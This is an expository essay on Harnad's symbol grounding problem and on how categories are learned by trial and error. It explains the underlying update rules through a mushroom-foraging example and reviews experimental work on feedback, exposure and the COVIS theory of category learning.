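# Learning categories by trial and error as a basis for the meaning of words

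## Why some words must be learned without definitions

The symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is the question of how words can mean something to a system when every definition consists of more words. One answer, developed by Harnad and colleagues since the 1980s, is that people, animals and some machines first learn to sort things by acting on them and finding out whether they acted correctly. Names come later, followed by definitions built from those names.

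*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes someone who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a word and finds a string of unfamiliar characters. Looking those up leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

Some of the circles are very short. 陳 (2025), in *從《說文解字注》中的「渾言」、「析言」看現代辭典釋義*, cites a pair from the *Shuowen Jiezi*, a Chinese dictionary about 1,900 years old, in which 菅, a grass, is defined as 茅, and 茅 as 菅. In other cases, a reader follows several definitions before reaching a circle. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, made up a dictionary of fifteen words in which an apple is a "red fruit", a fruit is an "eatable thing", "eatable" means "good", "good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good". Any dictionary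 that defines all the words it uses must contain circles. Suppose it has n words, and a reader keeps going from a word to one of the words in its definition. After n steps the reader has met n + 1 words, so at least one has come up twice. The reader will, as *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) puts it, "come full circle, never having learned a meaning at all". John Locke noticed the regress in 1690, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where he asked "where at last should we stop?" if the terms of one definition always needed another.

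Harnad thought that learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language. Scholars who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, but they draw on a first language, knowledge of the world and statistics on how often words occur. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, even with all of Chinese literature to read. Large language models learn from text on that scale, and researchers disagree about how they bear on his claim. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad holds that they have no grounding at all. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they get around the problem without solving it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that patterns of co-occurrence could ground their words if the patterns have the right causes.

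In 1990, Harnad argued against an older idea, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The philosopher John Searle had imagined following such rules by hand to answer messages in Chinese. His replies could pass for a native speaker's even though he understood none of them. Harnad concluded that the symbols in such a system have meaning only for the people who read them, like the words in a book. Defenders of the idea replied that the symbols get their meaning once something connects them to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that they were assuming the ability to pick out the things a symbol refers to, which is most of what a theory of the mind has to explain.

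### From sensory copies to descriptions

Harnad's own model has three layers, starting at the senses. The lowest consists of what he called iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. A learner can lay one copy over another and use the mismatch to judge whether two horses look the same and how much they differ, without knowing that either is a horse.

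Copies are not enough for recognising a horse as a horse. They might be if wide gaps separated all kinds of things, but there are far too many kinds and they shade into one another. The learner must therefore keep the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys and ignore the rest. *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as a sensory property, such as size, colour or smell, or something one can do with the object. A feature detector is whatever in the learner responds to the separating features. Its output, the categorical representation, is the second layer, and it lets the learner give one response, such as the name "horse", to all horses and to nothing else.

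On their own, such names are only labels. The learner reaches the third layer by combining them into statements about category membership. Harnad's example is "zebra", which he wrote as "horse" & "stripes". Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who has this description, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. The new word is connected to the world through the two words the learner already knows.

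Describing a zebra as a horse with stripes is loose, since a horse with painted stripes would also fit. Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, left the painted horse as an exercise for the reader. Blondin Massé and colleagues accept that definitions rarely give the full conditions for belonging to a category. They require only that a definition be close enough for most people to use the word correctly most of the time.

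Harnad acknowledged a larger gap in the model's middle layer, which was the lack of an explanation for how a learner finds the right features. He proposed neural networks, which could receive sensory copies with feedback about their names and adjust the weight given to each feature. By 1993 he called the network a placeholder for any mechanism that could find the right features.

### The right thing with the right kind of thing

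In this theory, a category is a kind of object, action, event, property or state whose members should all get the same response or name. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, described categorising as responding in systematically different ways to different kinds of thing, and he restricted it to systems that can adapt. Sand also moves differently when the wind changes direction, but this isn't categorising, because sand didn't learn to do it and can't make a mistake. A pigeon can learn to peck one key when it sees a black circle and another when it sees a white one. It pecks at random at first, then changes its behaviour depending on whether it gets food.

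On this view, a theory about behaviour also applies to words, because naming something is a response to it, like eating it or running away from it, except that the form of the response is arbitrary. Blondin Massé and colleagues describe the meaning of a word as close to a rule for picking out what it refers to. A learner that reliably responds in the right way to the right kind of thing already has such a rule, whether or not it can state it.

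Most words in a language name categories. Harnad invited readers to open a dictionary at random, pick half a dozen content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and check that each names a category. Words such as "if" and "the" have grammatical uses but do not refer to anything in the world, so the grounding problem does not arise for them. They are very common in speech, but Harnad estimates that content words make up 95 per cent or more of the different words in a language.

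His usual illustration is a world where the only food is mushrooms. In the 1993 version there are two varieties that look much alike, one edible and one mildly poisonous. A forager feels ill after eating some of them, so it begins to treat certain mushrooms as toadstools and avoid them. It may still get sick from a toadstool it took for a mushroom, or go hungry while a friend eats well on mushrooms the forager took for toadstools. Both outcomes are corrective feedback, a signal from the world or a teacher that shows whether a learner's own attempt was right or wrong. Over many attempts, the forager's feature detectors come to respond to whatever distinguishes the two varieties.

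What a forager learns about mushrooms is provisional, because the features it learns only have to separate edible mushrooms from the look-alikes that grow nearby. Harnad remarked in *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* that these look-alikes can differ between Tbilisi and Atlanta, so a forager that moves may have to start again. Feedback can also fail to arrive. In *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language*, Harnad (2002) imagined a toadstool that looks exactly like an edible mushroom and harms only the eater's great-grandchildren, so that no amount of tasting would reveal the difference.

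### Learning by trying and learning by being told

A forager who has learned to recognise toadstools by eating and avoiding them has grounded the word "toadstool" directly. Direct grounding means learning to recognise and respond to a word's referents through one's own senses and actions. The forager can then tell a companion that a toadstool is a white mushroom with red spots, which spares the companion the stomach aches. The companion grounds the word indirectly, through a definition or description whose words the hearer has already grounded.

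According to Harnad, a person can learn a category from a description only if speaker and hearer share a language and both already know what the words for its features refer to. The speaker must also know which features matter and state them. A hearer who has never learned to recognise red or spots learns nothing from a description that relies on those features. Adults nearly always meet these requirements, so they are easy to overlook.

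Harnad calls learning categories by trial and error "toil" and learning them from other people's words "theft". He regards the time and effort saved by theft as the main advantage of having language. In a computer simulation of mushroom foragers that he built with Angelo Cangelosi, those that learned by theft soon out-reproduced those that learned by toil. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) points out that if people could learn every word directly, there would be little reason to have words, since people use them to pass on what they have learned to others who have not learned it.

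In practice, people combine trial and error with instruction. Learning to tell the sex of newborn chicks traditionally takes years of trial and error under expert supervision, and the experts cannot say what they look for. Harnad says that the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar identified the useful features in 1987 and taught them to novices, who quickly became good at the task, though not as good as the best experts. The case shows how much time instruction can save, but not that words alone would have been enough, because the novices also had pictures.

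### Exposure, labelled examples and correction

Direct learning doesn't always involve mistakes, because some kinds of thing differ so plainly that looking is enough. Pérez-Gay and colleagues give elephants and zebras as an example, and Harnad notes that nobody meets a series of animals halfway between a camel and a giraffe. In exposure learning, the learner picks up such regularities from what they see or hear, without labels, reward or correction. This works less well when the differences are slight, or when the same things can be sorted in several ways. Chicks, for example, can be sorted by sex or by species, and looking at them doesn't show the learner which sorting someone wants.

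Labelled examples supply that information. A guide holds up one mushroom after another and says "edible" or "poisonous" while the learner watches. With corrective feedback, the learner first eats the mushroom or names it, then finds out whether that was right. Harnad calls both "supervised" learning, but the evidence on them has to be kept separate. If there are only two categories, "wrong" is as informative as a label, but if there are twenty, it rules out only one. A label requires somebody who already knows the category, so labels cannot explain how the first person learned it, whereas getting sick from a mushroom requires no teacher. This is the best reason to make feedback from consequences central to the theory for categories that exposure does not reveal, even if most people learn most of their words in easier ways.

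According to Pérez-Gay and colleagues, people have inborn feature detectors for some categories, including colours, speech sounds and basic facial expressions. Frogs hatch with detectors for bugs. In the zebra example, Harnad suspects that stripe detectors are largely inborn while horse detectors take real learning. He treats evolution as trial and error on a longer timescale, in which animals that misjudged colours left fewer descendants. The philosopher Jerry Fodor sometimes wrote as though nearly all categories were inborn. Harnad replies by returning to the half-dozen words from the dictionary and asking whether we were born knowing what belongs to each category. This is more an appeal to common sense than a proof, but the argument from the regress of definitions holds whoever is right, because an inborn detector can ground a word as well as a learned one.

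### What the proposal has to show

The regress shows that people must learn some words by means other than definition, but not that they do so by trial and error, or even through the senses. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* says that the other means is "probably" sensorimotor experience, but this part of the theory needs evidence.

This account first needs evidence that learners can acquire categories by trial and error, including categories whose features are hard to see or describe, and that this learning changes them in a way that could support a name. Learners must then attach names to those categories. A child or a robot that has learned "cup" must apply the word to new cups, and must do the same with words for actions and properties, which are harder to point at. Finally, the directly grounded words must be enough to define the others. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*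 reports that this takes few words, from 373 for one dictionary to 1,396 for a larger one, but a learner must also be able to use a definition made from such words to recognise the thing defined.

A learner that succeeded at all of this still might not understand anything. Harnad has said since 1993 that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that nobody can prove grounding either necessary or sufficient for meaning. He is betting that a robot able to do everything people do with words and things would have a mind. Experiments can test the narrower claim that a word is grounded when its user can pick out what it refers to.

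## How a category is learned from right and wrong attempts

A forager learning to tell mushrooms from toadstools looks at, smells or touches something, acts on it, finds out the result and adjusts before the next attempt. Adjusting is the hard step, because a stomach ache shows that eating a toadstool was a mistake, but not which of its features the forager should have avoided. Computer scientists use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which features or actions led to a success or failure.

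### Adjusting after a meal

Suppose the learner notices five features, A to E, each of which a mushroom either has or lacks. Every feature has a weight, a number that counts in favour of eating if it is positive and against eating if it is negative. A further number, the bias, counts for every mushroom whatever its features. The learner adds the bias to the weights of the features it can see, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability that the mushroom is good. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive total gives nearly 1. Statisticians call such a learner a logistic classifier. After each meal it applies this rule:

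change in weight = learning rate × (outcome − predicted probability) × feature

The outcome is 1 for a good mushroom and 0 for a bad one. Each feature is 1 if the mushroom has it and 0 if not, so the weights of absent features don't change. The bias changes every time, as if it were the weight of a feature that all mushrooms have.

Suppose all the weights and the bias start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The learner gives a mushroom with features A and C a 0.5 probability of being good, eats it, and finds that it is good. The error is 1 − 0.5, so the weights of A and C and the bias each rise to 0.25. The next mushroom has B and C. Their weights and the bias add up to 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. The learner eats it and gets sick. The error is 0 − 0.62, so the weights of B and C and the bias each fall by 0.31, B to −0.31 and C and the bias to −0.06. A was absent, so its weight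 stays at 0.25.

After the first meal, the learner gave A and C equal credit because it had no reason to prefer either. After the second, it took away C's credit because C had now appeared in one good mushroom and one bad one. It did this without being told that C was a poor guide. But it had still learned little from two meals. If it met the same two mushrooms again, it would give the good one a probability of 0.53 and the bad one 0.39.

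This rule needs the correct answer. A bad meal supplies it only because there were two options, so that if eating was wrong, leaving the mushroom alone was right. Policy gradient methods, a family of techniques for learning from reward, need only a number for how well the attempt went. In the simplest version the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × reward × (action − probability of eating) × feature

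The action is 1 if the learner ate and 0 if it did not, and the probability is now the learner's own probability of eating. The reward is +1 for a good meal, −1 for a bad one and 0 for walking past. The first meal then has the same effect as before. After the second, B falls only to −0.19, and C and the bias end at 0.06. The difference comes from the term in brackets, which is 1 − 0.62. The more inclined this learner was to eat, the less a bad meal changes it, whereas the logistic classifier changes most after a confident mistake. Programmers often subtract the expected reward from the actual reward, so that the size of the change depends on how surprising the result was.

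If a learner chooses among K names and is told only that the choice was wrong, K − 1 names remain possible. With twenty names and no idea which is right, being told the correct name provides about 4.3 bits of information, while learning that one guess was wrong provides about 0.07. The reward-only rule makes the failed name less likely next time and spreads the lost probability among the other nineteen, most of which are also wrong.

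Both rules also depend on the learner continuing to eat. After the two meals above, the logistic classifier gives a mushroom whose only feature is D a 0.48 probability of being good, just because the bias has dropped a little. If the learner eats only mushrooms rated above 0.5, it will leave that one and every later one like it. Even if they are all good, it will never find out, because an uneaten mushroom produces no outcome to put into the formula. A learner can avoid this by sometimes trying things it expects to be bad, but this is risky when some mushrooms are poisonous.

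People give some of the features in view more credit than others. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, reanalysed eye-tracking records from six category-learning experiments to see where people looked after answering. In one experiment, 204 students sorted pictures of invented microorganisms into four categories. Each picture had three parts, two of which mattered on any given trial, and after answering, the students could study the picture and the right answer for as long as they liked. Across the experiments, people looked more at the features that mattered and studied the picture for longer after a mistake. As they learned, they increasingly skipped the feedback altogether. The logistic rule does something roughly similar to this skipping, because it makes smaller changes as its predictions improve, but it has nothing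 like the choice of where to look.

### Actions and properties

The same cycle can teach a learner kinds of action if the features describe a movement instead of an object. A child trying to get into containers varies the grip, direction and force, and the outcome is whether the container opens. Twisting a lid, peeling back foil and pressing a catch look very different, but they end up in one category because they all open the container. Twisting the same lid the wrong way ends up in a different category, even though it looks much like twisting it the right way. The child could later learn "open" as the name for the category of actions that work.

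Some properties of objects can also be detected only through action. A mushroom's spots are visible before anyone eats it, and eating only shows what they signify, but a full carton and an empty one can look identical. Someone who lifts an empty carton expecting it to be full will jerk it upwards, and the size of that mistake gives information about the carton's weight. Things that need a hard pull can then form a category, "heavy", whatever their colour or shape. The categories "slippery", "brittle" and "sticky" can be learned in the same way.

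### Pigeons and photographs

Animals without language learn categories by trial and error. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported training pigeons to peck a key only when they saw a photograph with people in it. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recalled that the birds learned this "rapidly and well" and could also sort photographs they had never seen. Most laboratory work on discrimination had used a few simple stimuli because researchers assumed that the learning process was the same whatever the animal had to tell apart. Herrnstein and colleagues doubted this and thought that experimenters should also test natural categories, which are open-ended and in which no two examples are alike.

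Pigeons in later experiments learned to pick out flowers, cars, trees, chairs, cats and dogs. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) concluded that pigeons probably reduce complex pictures to a few visual features or dimensions. A pigeon that pecks correctly at new photographs has therefore learned something that separates photographs with people from those without. That is enough to respond correctly, but it may be much less than a human observer would take "person" to mean.

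### Testing rules and forming habits

A person might learn much more than the logistic classifier from the same two mushrooms. Suppose the person considers only simple rules, such as "it is good if it has A" or "it is good if it lacks A". Five features allow ten such rules. The good mushroom eliminates five of them and the bad one eliminates three more, which leaves "good if it has A" and "good if it lacks B". One more well-chosen mushroom would decide between them. But if none of the ten rules is true, this learner won't find the right one.

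COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), a theory that the psychologist Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998, holds that people learn in both ways. Paul and Ashby (2013), in *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning*, illustrate it with striped discs that vary in the thickness and tilt of their stripes. The members of a rule-based category fit a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "thick stripes". In an information-integration category, the learner has to combine thickness and tilt in a way that is hard to put into words. If each disc is plotted on a graph of thickness against tilt, the line between two information-integration categories runs diagonally. With a typical pair of these categories, a perfect learner can classify nearly every disc correctly, while someone using the best rule about one feature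 gets 82 per cent right.

According to COVIS, the verbal system holds a candidate rule in working memory, tries it out and replaces it if it fails. This system depends largely on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The procedural system depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps us learn actions. In Paul and Ashby's computer model, the procedural system has a grid of 625 input units, each of which responds most strongly to one combination of thickness and tilt and less strongly to similar ones. Every input unit connects to two output units, one for each category, and the output unit with the larger total input gives the response. If a connection's input and output units were both active, the connection becomes stronger when the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger, then rises above its baseline, and weaker when it falls below.

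Dopamine suits this role because it seems to track surprise. Lim, Fiez and Holt (2014), in *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?*, review recordings from the dopamine cells of primates. At first these cells fire when a reward arrives. Once the animal has learned that a cue comes before the reward, they begin to fire at the cue, and if the reward doesn't follow, dopamine drops. This pattern is close to the difference between actual and expected reward that programmers use. In people, the striatum can respond to the feedback "wrong" much as it does to a reward, if the feedback helps the person do better next time.

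COVIS also includes a rule for choosing which system gives each answer. In the original theory, each system has a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how often it has been right. A correct suggestion raises the score by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1, and an incorrect one lowers it by a fixed fraction of its current value. The verbal system starts at 0.99 and the procedural system at 0.01. If both fractions are a tenth, one mistake lowers the verbal system's score to about 0.89, and one success raises the procedural system's score to about 0.11. On every trial, COVIS multiplies each system's score by that system's confidence about the item, and the system with the higher product responds.

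Ashby has since tested this part of the theory and rejected it. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (Ashby, 2026) compares simulated learners that switched systems in various ways with results from real people. The original switching rule correctly predicts that most people abandon one-feature rules for categories like the discs above. It wrongly predicts that they will do the same when the categories overlap so much that a perfect learner would get only 69 per cent right and the best simple rule gets 56 per cent. About 70 per cent of the ten people who did that task kept to a simple rule. The switching rule also fails on categories that people could sort perfectly by using a rule for some items and the procedural system for others. Only two of 53 people seemed to do that, and most used a rule that was right 90 per cent of the time. The models that matched all three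 results switched to the procedural system only when the rules were doing badly and that system was already doing fairly well.

For that to work, the procedural system must learn while the verbal system still controls the responses. Ashby cites an experiment in which one group practised an information-integration task for 600 trials while another sorted the same kinds of item by simple rules. Both groups then did 200 trials of the information-integration task and performed equally well. The rule-based practice gave no benefit when its feedback was delayed by 2.5 seconds. Paul and Ashby's simulations suggest that the procedural system first copies the imperfect rule and later refines it.

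### When feedback comes late

That short delay matters because, in COVIS, a connection can change for only a few seconds after it has been active, so dopamine released later does not strengthen it. A rule can be held in working memory for longer. COVIS therefore predicts that delayed feedback will impair the learning of information-integration categories but not rule-based ones. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, tested this with delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds. People who received delayed feedback learned essentially nothing about the information-integration categories.

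Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014), in *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning*, withheld feedback until people had sorted six items, which were rectangles of dots that varied in size and density. People then received the results of their correct answers together, followed by the results of their mistakes. Deferring feedback this way did not harm learning of the rule-based categories, but it eliminated learning of the information-integration categories, and people given these fell back on simple rules that fitted them badly. *One-back reinforcement dissociates implicit-procedural and explicit-declarative category learning* describes a related experiment in which the result of each answer arrived one trial late, which again harmed learning only in the information-integration task.

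When feedback is deferred in this way, someone who hears four high tones and two low ones knows that four answers were right, but not which four. A person who has used the rule "large rectangles are A" for all six trials can judge it by that count, since the rule was right four times. But the count is little help in adjusting the response to a particular rectangle. Neither of the update rules for the mushrooms could use it directly, because each needs to match an outcome to the features that came before it.

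Mike Le Pelley, Ben Newell and Robert Nosofsky replied in 2019 that the experiment had compared an easy task with a hard one, because the rule involved one feature and the information-integration categories involved two. They added a rule about two features, using lines that varied in length and tilt, and found that deferred feedback hurt learning of this rule as much as learning of the information-integration categories. On their account, a single learning system can explain the results, and deferred feedback causes more trouble when there is more to remember.

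But they had changed the stimuli as well as the rule. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. Each person sorted 600 items and heard feedback tones either after each answer or together after every six answers. The results below are for the last 100 items and exclude people who had not learned by then.

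| Items | Category | Correct with immediate feedback | Correct with deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | One-feature rule | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Information-integration | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | Two-feature rule and information-integration, averaged | 82% | 71% |
| Lines, second experiment | Two-feature rule | 82% | 74% |
| Dots | Two-feature rule | 76% | 72% |
| Dots | Information-integration | 84% | 70% |
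| Dots, repeat | Two-feature rule | 75% | 72% |
| Dots, repeat | Information-integration | 82% | 70% |

Both earlier findings held up with their original stimuli. With lines, late feedback impaired learning of both kinds of category to a similar degree. With dots, it impaired learning of the information-integration categories much more, even though both tasks now involved two features. The information-integration task was not simply harder, because with immediate feedback people did better on it than on the two-feature rule. In the first of the two dot comparisons, 11 of the 20 people who received late feedback on information-integration categories failed to learn and were left out of the averages. In the repeat, only three of 24 failed, and the pattern was the same.

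Both accounts have trouble explaining these results. Nothing in COVIS predicts a difference between dots and lines. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that the features of the dot patterns may be hard to make out, so people given the two-feature rule use only one feature, which they can learn despite the delay. The scores are consistent with this, since people could get about three-quarters of the items right by attending only to the size of the rectangles. But the same difficulty should have led people to use one feature in the information-integration task too, and a single-system account would still have to explain why delayed feedback did so much more harm there.

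A broader objection is that a single process can produce different effects on two tasks. If accuracy on both tasks depends on that process but rises at different rates, a small setback to the process can lower one score noticeably and barely move the other. In *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) used a stricter test. They plotted accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other for every condition. If a single process lies behind both, the points should fall on one rising curve. Results from an earlier experiment, in which people had to swap their response buttons after training, did fall on one curve, although supporters of COVIS had counted the effect of the swap as evidence for two systems.

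Under the stricter test, delayed feedback produced signs of more than one process only in some conditions. Dunn and colleagues found these signs when people were told only whether they were right and a pattern filled the screen during the wait. The difference between the tasks disappeared when a fixed pattern that looked less like the items was used instead, and it shrank when people who made a mistake saw the correct category. The large effect of the pattern is hard to explain if delay impairs learning only by letting connections in the striatum become inactive.

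Even a one-feature rule may have a part that people learn gradually. Someone who knows that thickness matters must still find out how thick is thick enough. In *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026) told people which feature mattered and had them find the boundary. People learned it more slowly when feedback was delayed by 3.5 seconds, but not when a wait of the same length followed the feedback. In a second experiment, people had to discover which of six two-valued features mattered, and delaying feedback made no significant difference. This suggests that people may find the feature by testing rules and place the boundary by something more like habit. The evidence is fragile, because the first result rests on 42 of the 59 participants and the difference disappeared when Crossley and colleagues included all 59.

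Ashby considers the evidence for separate systems overwhelming and says that no single-system account can explain all of it. Some of his best evidence comes from other species. Rule-based and information-integration tasks can be made identical except that the line between the categories is rotated. Humans and monkeys learn the rule-based version faster, but pigeons and rats learn both at the same rate, as one would expect if they had no system for testing rules. Other evidence depends on inferring people's strategies from their answers, a method that Edmunds and colleagues avoided because it often misclassifies the strategies. It is also unclear how much of information-integration learning people are unable to put into words. Wills, Le Pelley, Milton and colleagues (2019) object that reviews in favour of two systems leave out evidence that people readily report explicit strategies in these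 tasks.

People who got prompt feedback were over 80 per cent correct on categories with no simple rule. This result matters more for the grounding of words than the number of learning systems. People could attach a name to such a category and use it fairly reliably, but they would have trouble teaching it to others with a definition. Such categories are therefore good candidates for words that each person has to learn directly.

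### Features that always occur together

Even unlimited prompt feedback leaves some questions open. Suppose every good mushroom in a forest has both a ring on its stem and a pale cap, and no bad mushroom has either. The logistic classifier changes the weights on these two features by the same amount after every meal, so if they start equal they stay equal. Another learner might start with a hunch that rings matter and end up with most of the weight on the ring. If the two weights add up to the same total for both learners, they make the same prediction about every mushroom in the forest and get the same rewards.

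They disagree only when they come across a mushroom with a ring and a dark cap. Suppose three learners each have a bias of 0 and two weights that add up to 2. The learner that has put all the weight on the ring gives this mushroom a probability of 0.88, the one that has split the weight equally gives it 0.73, and the one that has put all the weight on the cap gives it 0.5. More meals in the old forest would not have reduced this disagreement. The person testing rules was in the same position after two mushrooms, when "has A" and "lacks B" both fitted, and needed a mushroom with both features or neither to decide between them.

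People who know a correct rule may still learn a feature that goes along with it. Ashby describes an experiment by Priya Kalra and colleagues, who gave people a rule that sorted every item correctly and told them to use it every time. The participants' answers also came to depend on a feature that the rule did not mention but that gave some information about the category. Testing pigeons on new photographs doesn't show whether they have learned the category or a feature that goes along with it. If photographs of people nearly always show faces, hands and clothes, a bird that responds to any one of these will do well on both old and new pictures.

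Two speakers could therefore use a word in the same way for years while relying on different features, and discover this only when they met an unusual case. With mushrooms, they have to wait for such a case or for someone to tell them which feature matters, but with actions, a learner can often produce one. For example, a child who has always opened a bottle by pressing and twisting the cap at the same time can try twisting without pressing.

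## When exposure is enough and when correction is needed

Harnad thinks looking is enough when an obvious gap separates one kind of thing from another, but learners need correction when the features that matter do not stand out. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, he and Cangelosi wrote that the basis for sorting things correctly is often "far from obvious".

Part of this claim is true almost by definition. If a category depends on what the learner should do with its members, the learner needs information that looking at them does not provide.

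The rest of the claim, that learners will not pick out an inconspicuous feature until their mistakes make them search for it, could be false. If they can pick it out just by looking, they may form the category mostly through exposure, and a few corrections would be enough to attach a response to it.

### Sorting without any feedback

In 1999, Ashby and two colleagues had people sort 800 lines of varying length and tilt into two categories. The experimenters said a perfect score was possible, but never told people whether an answer was right. Everyone found the boundary when the categories differed only in length or only in tilt, but nobody found it when it ran diagonally, as it does in information-integration categories. They all sorted by length alone or by tilt alone, even when the experimenters urged them to use both. In a separate experiment with feedback after every line, everyone learned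 the diagonal boundary.

The size of the gap doesn't explain this, because the gap was wider between the diagonal categories. On a graph of length against tilt, their centres were about twice as far apart as those of the one-feature categories, and neither pair overlapped. Exposure seems to be enough only if the gap also lies along a feature the learner is already inclined to use.

People can miss the difference between two categories even when the categories are far apart. Ell and Ashby (2011), in *The impact of category separation on unsupervised categorization*, kept two clusters as far apart as in earlier studies, but let the members of each cluster vary noticeably in the feature that separated them. People sorted these badly without feedback, and many never worked out which feature mattered. Mushrooms of a single species also vary in size and colour, so a forager's task resembles this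 one more than it resembles sorting two tidy sets of lines.

Even without a gap, exposure can still change how people group things if some forms appear more often than others. Broedelet, Boersma and Rispens (2022), in *School-Aged Children Learn Novel Categories on the Basis of Distributional Information*, turned a photograph of one toy into a photograph of another in ten equal steps, giving eleven images. They showed these images, without names, 288 times in total to each of 49 Dutch children aged seven to nine. One group saw images 3 and 7 most often, and the other saw images 5 and 9 most often. Images 4, 6 and 8 were equally common for both groups.

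Afterwards, the children were asked whether image 6 looked more like 4 or 8. The first group, which had often seen an image between 6 and 8, chose 8 in 41 per cent of answers. The second group, which had often seen an image between 4 and 6, chose 8 in only 25 per cent. Both groups preferred image 4 overall, as did 32 adults who had not had the exposure phase, so the frequencies shifted the preference without reversing it. The children were also only judging likeness, not treating two kinds of toy differently.

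Earlier experiments of this sort compared a series with one common image in the middle to a series with two, nearer the ends. The second series is also more spread out, and when other researchers made the spread equal, the difference in learning probably disappeared. Broedelet and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups two common images.

### Three days of birds

People did much worse with lookalike birds when they had no useful feedback. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, van der Linden, Murre and van Turennout (2008) designed six colourless birds that differed slightly in the beak, tail, belly and other parts, then blended them in varying proportions. Twelve people spent about two hours a day for three days judging whether each bird was the same type as the one before. For two of the types, after each answer they saw a message correctly marking it right or wrong. For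 two others, the messages were random, and nobody warned the participants.

With random messages, participants stayed between 55 and 65 per cent correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With accurate messages, the same people reached about 90 per cent for birds close to a pure type and over 80 per cent even for blends that were only 55 per cent one type.

In the random condition, which Van der Linden and colleagues call "visual exposure", participants received random feedback rather than none. Someone who had noticed the right difference between two beaks would often have read "wrong" after a correct answer, and might have given up on beaks. The brain scans taken after training are consistent with this. Compared with birds that participants had not trained on, part of the right fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects,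 responded more strongly to birds that had come with accurate feedback and less strongly to those that had come with random feedback. Among the birds with random feedback, the response was weakest for those closest to a pure type. People may have learned to ignore the features that distinguished these birds. Repetition alone could also explain the weaker response, since it often reduces responses in such regions.

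The experiment is good evidence that accurate correction works on hard categories. It is weaker evidence that exposure fails, because the participants might have done better if they had looked at the birds without receiving any messages.

### Seeing the name before or after guessing

One guide might name each mushroom as soon as it comes into view, while another waits for the forager to guess before naming it. Both provide the same amount of information, so if guessing itself helps, foragers should learn more from the second guide.

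Ashby, Maddox and Bohil compared the two methods in 2002, using lines like those in the 1999 study. Some people saw the letter A or B and then the line, while others saw the line and then the letter. Everyone took occasional tests without the letters. In the last test, the order made little difference to people learning one-feature categories, who averaged 95 per cent. People learning the diagonal categories averaged 83 per cent, and did substantially better if the letter came after the line. Among those who also had to press a key for A or B during training, 70 per cent of the letter-first learners used simple rules in the last two tests, compared with 30 per cent of the line-first learners.

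The logistic rule suggests why the order might matter. After each meal, it adjusted the forager's weights only in response to errors in prediction. Someone who already knows that the next line is an A has nothing to predict, so they have no error to learn from unless they ignore the letter and make a prediction anyway.

Half the people in the 2002 experiment did not have to press a key during training, and this made no reliable difference to their scores. As Ashby and colleagues pointed out, they may have answered silently. The finding still matters for a theory in which learners act on things and experience the results, because a silent prediction may work as well as an action, at least with pictures.

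COVIS attributes the effect of order to the procedural system, which needs feedback soon after a response. Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training for both rule-based and information-integration*, suspected a simpler explanation, because the one-feature categories in the 2002 study were easier, lay closer together and required attention to one feature instead of two. The study also had only five people in each condition.

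Edmunds and colleagues therefore gave 80 people 600 lines for which both length and tilt mattered. Half of the people could use a rule in words, that short, upright lines are A and all others are B. The rest had categories separated by a diagonal boundary. Guessing before seeing the letter helped by a similar amount with both kinds of category. The results were between five and six times more probable if guessing helped equally with both than if it helped about 15 percentage points more with the diagonal categories, roughly the difference suggested by the 2002 results. In a second experiment, 40 people learned an easier rule about two features, and guessing still helped. Judging by their answers, 90 per cent of the people who guessed ended up using the right rule, compared with 65 per cent of those who saw the letter first.

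On this evidence, correction helps most when a learner has to use several features, whether or not a short sentence could describe how to combine them. This differs a little from Harnad's version, in which the features are hard to notice. Length and tilt are both easy to see but hard to use together. A sentence describing how to combine them would still be useful. When Edmunds and colleagues asked people in the first experiment how they had sorted the lines, 45 per cent of those who described a strategy for the rule-based categories got the rule right, but nobody described the diagonal boundary correctly.

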